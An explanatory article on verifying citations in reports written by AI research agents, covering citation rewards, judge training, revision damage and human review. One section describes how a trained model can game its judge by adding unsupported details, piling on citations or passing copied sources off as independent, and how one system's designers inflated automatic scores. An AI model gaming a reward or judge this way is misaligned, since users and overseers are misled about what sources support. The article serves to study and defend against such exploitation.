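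One solution is to add a reward for citations, but only when the answer is right. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) uses

reward = (1 − α) × A + α × A × C

where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, C is a citation score between 0 and 1, and α sets the weight of the citations. If α were 0.3, a correct answer would earn 1.0 with the best citations and 0.7 with the worst. A wrong answer earns nothing, so the model can't make up for errors with good citations. But it also learns nothing about citing from questions it always gets wrong.

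### How a model can exploit the judge

When a judge's score becomes a reward, training favors whatever the judge accepts. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a training method for research agents, prompts its judge to count a statement as fully supported if the source supports "most information" in it. The statement "1,640 of the 2,150 people ordered to leave did so, most of them by bus (P102)" would probably pass even if the source didn't mention buses. A model trained on such verdicts gets no reward for removing the invented detail, and may learn that it can add one to each sentence without penalty. The method also bases 40% of the citation reward on how the citations are structured, and a model can earn that share without improving how well its sources support its statements.

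A judge can also respond to a feature that only correlates with answer quality. In an early version of their training data, Zhao and colleagues found emphatic wording in about 81% of the answers that weighed conflicting sources badly. A judge could have learned to penalise the tone, and a writer trained on its verdicts could have learned to sound neutral while still relying on the weaker source. The researchers rewrote these examples in a neutral tone.

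A model can also exploit a reward by adding citations in bulk. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write and answer peer reviews, penalises any output with more than 3.5 citations per source. The people who design a system can inflate its score too. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system for writing fact-checking articles whose last step repairs badly formatted citations and ensures that sources count towards recall, even if no specific claim cites them. The paper acknowledges that this step improves the automatic scores without checking whether the sources support any claim.

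### Training with the cross-source checks

Zhao and colleagues also trained small models to apply their six checks. Before this training, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B gave exactly the right verdict for 38.3% of the test examples. Training it to imitate a larger model's reasoning raised this to 54.7%, reinforcement learning alone raised it to 73.5%, and combining the two raised it to 83.9%. The best model without this training, GLM-5.3-Flash, reached 86.6%, but it has 80 times as many parameters and wrote more than six times as much text per verdict.

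They then trained another model, Qwen3-8B, to write answers from a fixed set of retrieved pages, with the trained judge as the only reward. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no part in that training, scored Qwen3-8B's answers to 512 questions before and after the training and labelled each answer by the first check it failed.

| Label | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no relevant citation) | 186 | 20 |
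| 2 (only one page supports the claim) | 42 | 4 |
| 3 (all support has the same origin) | 123 | 172 |
| 4 (ignores a conflict) | 63 | 110 |
| 5 or 6 (misreports the evidence or weighs it badly) | 73 | 156 |
| 7 (passes every check) | 25 | 50 |
| Average label | 2.83 | 4.19 |

Most of the gain comes from the first two rows. After training, 488 answers passed the first two checks, up from 284, and their average label rose from 4.16 to 4.34. The share of these answers that passed every check rose only from 9% to 10%. This comparison may be slightly unfair to the trained model, since the additional answers could be on harder questions. Still, the model mainly learned to cite several relevant pages, and made much less progress on recognising copies and handling conflicts.

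The experiment used only one writing model and didn't measure whether the answers became more accurate. It does include a useful idea for detecting exploitation. If all the retrieved pages on a question have the same origin, no honest answer should get a label above 3, so a higher label means that the judge made a mistake or that the writer has learned to pass copies off as independent sources.

### When a revision damages the rest of the report

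Correcting a report can also damage sentences that were fine. In January 2026, *Beyond Single-shot Writing* tested how well five research agents revise their own reports. The questions came from three collections that list the points a good report should cover for each question. A model simulated the user and asked for a missing point or a different format, or told the agent to reflect on its report and revise it. The researchers then counted how many of the points already covered had become worse or disappeared.

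The agents made more than 90% of the requested changes in most tests. But when the user asked the agents to add one missing point, they damaged an average of 31% of the points they had already covered. When the user asked for a new format, which shouldn't affect the content, they damaged 21%. The next table adds the change in the share of cited claims that the cited pages support, averaged over the three collections. It leaves out the fifth agent, whose developers hadn't trained it to cite.

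| Agent | Points damaged, adding a point | Change in support | Points damaged, new format | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research (o4-mini) | 29.7% | −14.5 points | 14.8% | −14.4 points |
| Perplexity Sonar | 34.3% | −19.5 points | 27.8% | −33.8 points |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 38.6% | −6.9 points | 23.9% | −3.6 points |
| DR Tulu | 23.5% | −4.8 points | 14.0% | −2.3 points |

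The judge checked the citations against a small model's summaries of the pages, so it may have missed some support, but it used summaries both before and after the revision. Further rounds of revision didn't solve the problem. By the fourth version of its report, Perplexity's agent had kept only 66% of the points users had asked for during the revisions.

The researchers tried two remedies on two of the agents. One turned the user's request into a step-by-step editing plan, and the other gave the revision to a separate model that follows instructions well and can search the web. When the user asked OpenAI's agent for a missing point, the plan cut the share of earlier points damaged from 29.6% to 16.1%, and the separate model cut it to 10.7%. Neither remedy helped the citations, whose support fell by 22 points with no remedy, 26 with the plan and 30 with the separate model. In a small trial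 of OpenAI's larger o3 agent on ten questions, 19% of the earlier points were damaged, so a stronger model may reduce the problem without removing it.

Both remedies still had a model rewrite the whole report. To repair one citation, a program can instead give the model only the faulty sentence and the relevant snippets, then replace that sentence and leave the rest of the report unchanged. The program also has to find any later sentences that depend on the old one. If it corrects "2,150 people left" to "1,640 people left", for example, "so everyone obeyed the order" may no longer be supported.

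### What a final check costs, and where to start

Rerunning the whole agent to fix a few sentences is expensive. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* estimates that a single report from OpenAI's o3 agent costs $5 to $8. Checking individual claims should cost much less, though the studies mostly give relative prices. AtomCite's check of text and images costs two to three times as much as a check of the text alone. A cheap judge is a sensible start, since Leung and colleagues found no reliable advantage in expensive ones. Training costs more up front. The 200 training steps in Zhao and colleagues' experiment took about 300,000 calls to the judge, but a developer pays for them only once.

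Human review is the slowest part of checking a report. In an hour, a person can check only about 15 of the 100 claims in a long report, so it matters which claims they choose. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) proposes a final check that first picks out the claims that the report's conclusion depends on. An agent then searches for independent evidence on each one. It keeps the claim if the evidence supports it, corrects it if the evidence contradicts it, and otherwise qualifies or removes it.

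Before any of this, a program can check all 100 claims at almost no cost and flag those that have no citation or contain a figure that isn't on the cited page. A cheap judge can then read the rest. The person should spend the hour first on claims that answer the user's question, then on those that could do harm if wrong, and then on figures the system combined from several pages, where most invented claims arise. In the flood report, the person should check "1,640 people left" well before the date of the council's meeting. Three or four of the 15 should be random picks from the unflagged claims, because the others were chosen for being important or doubtful and can't show how reliable the rest of the report is.
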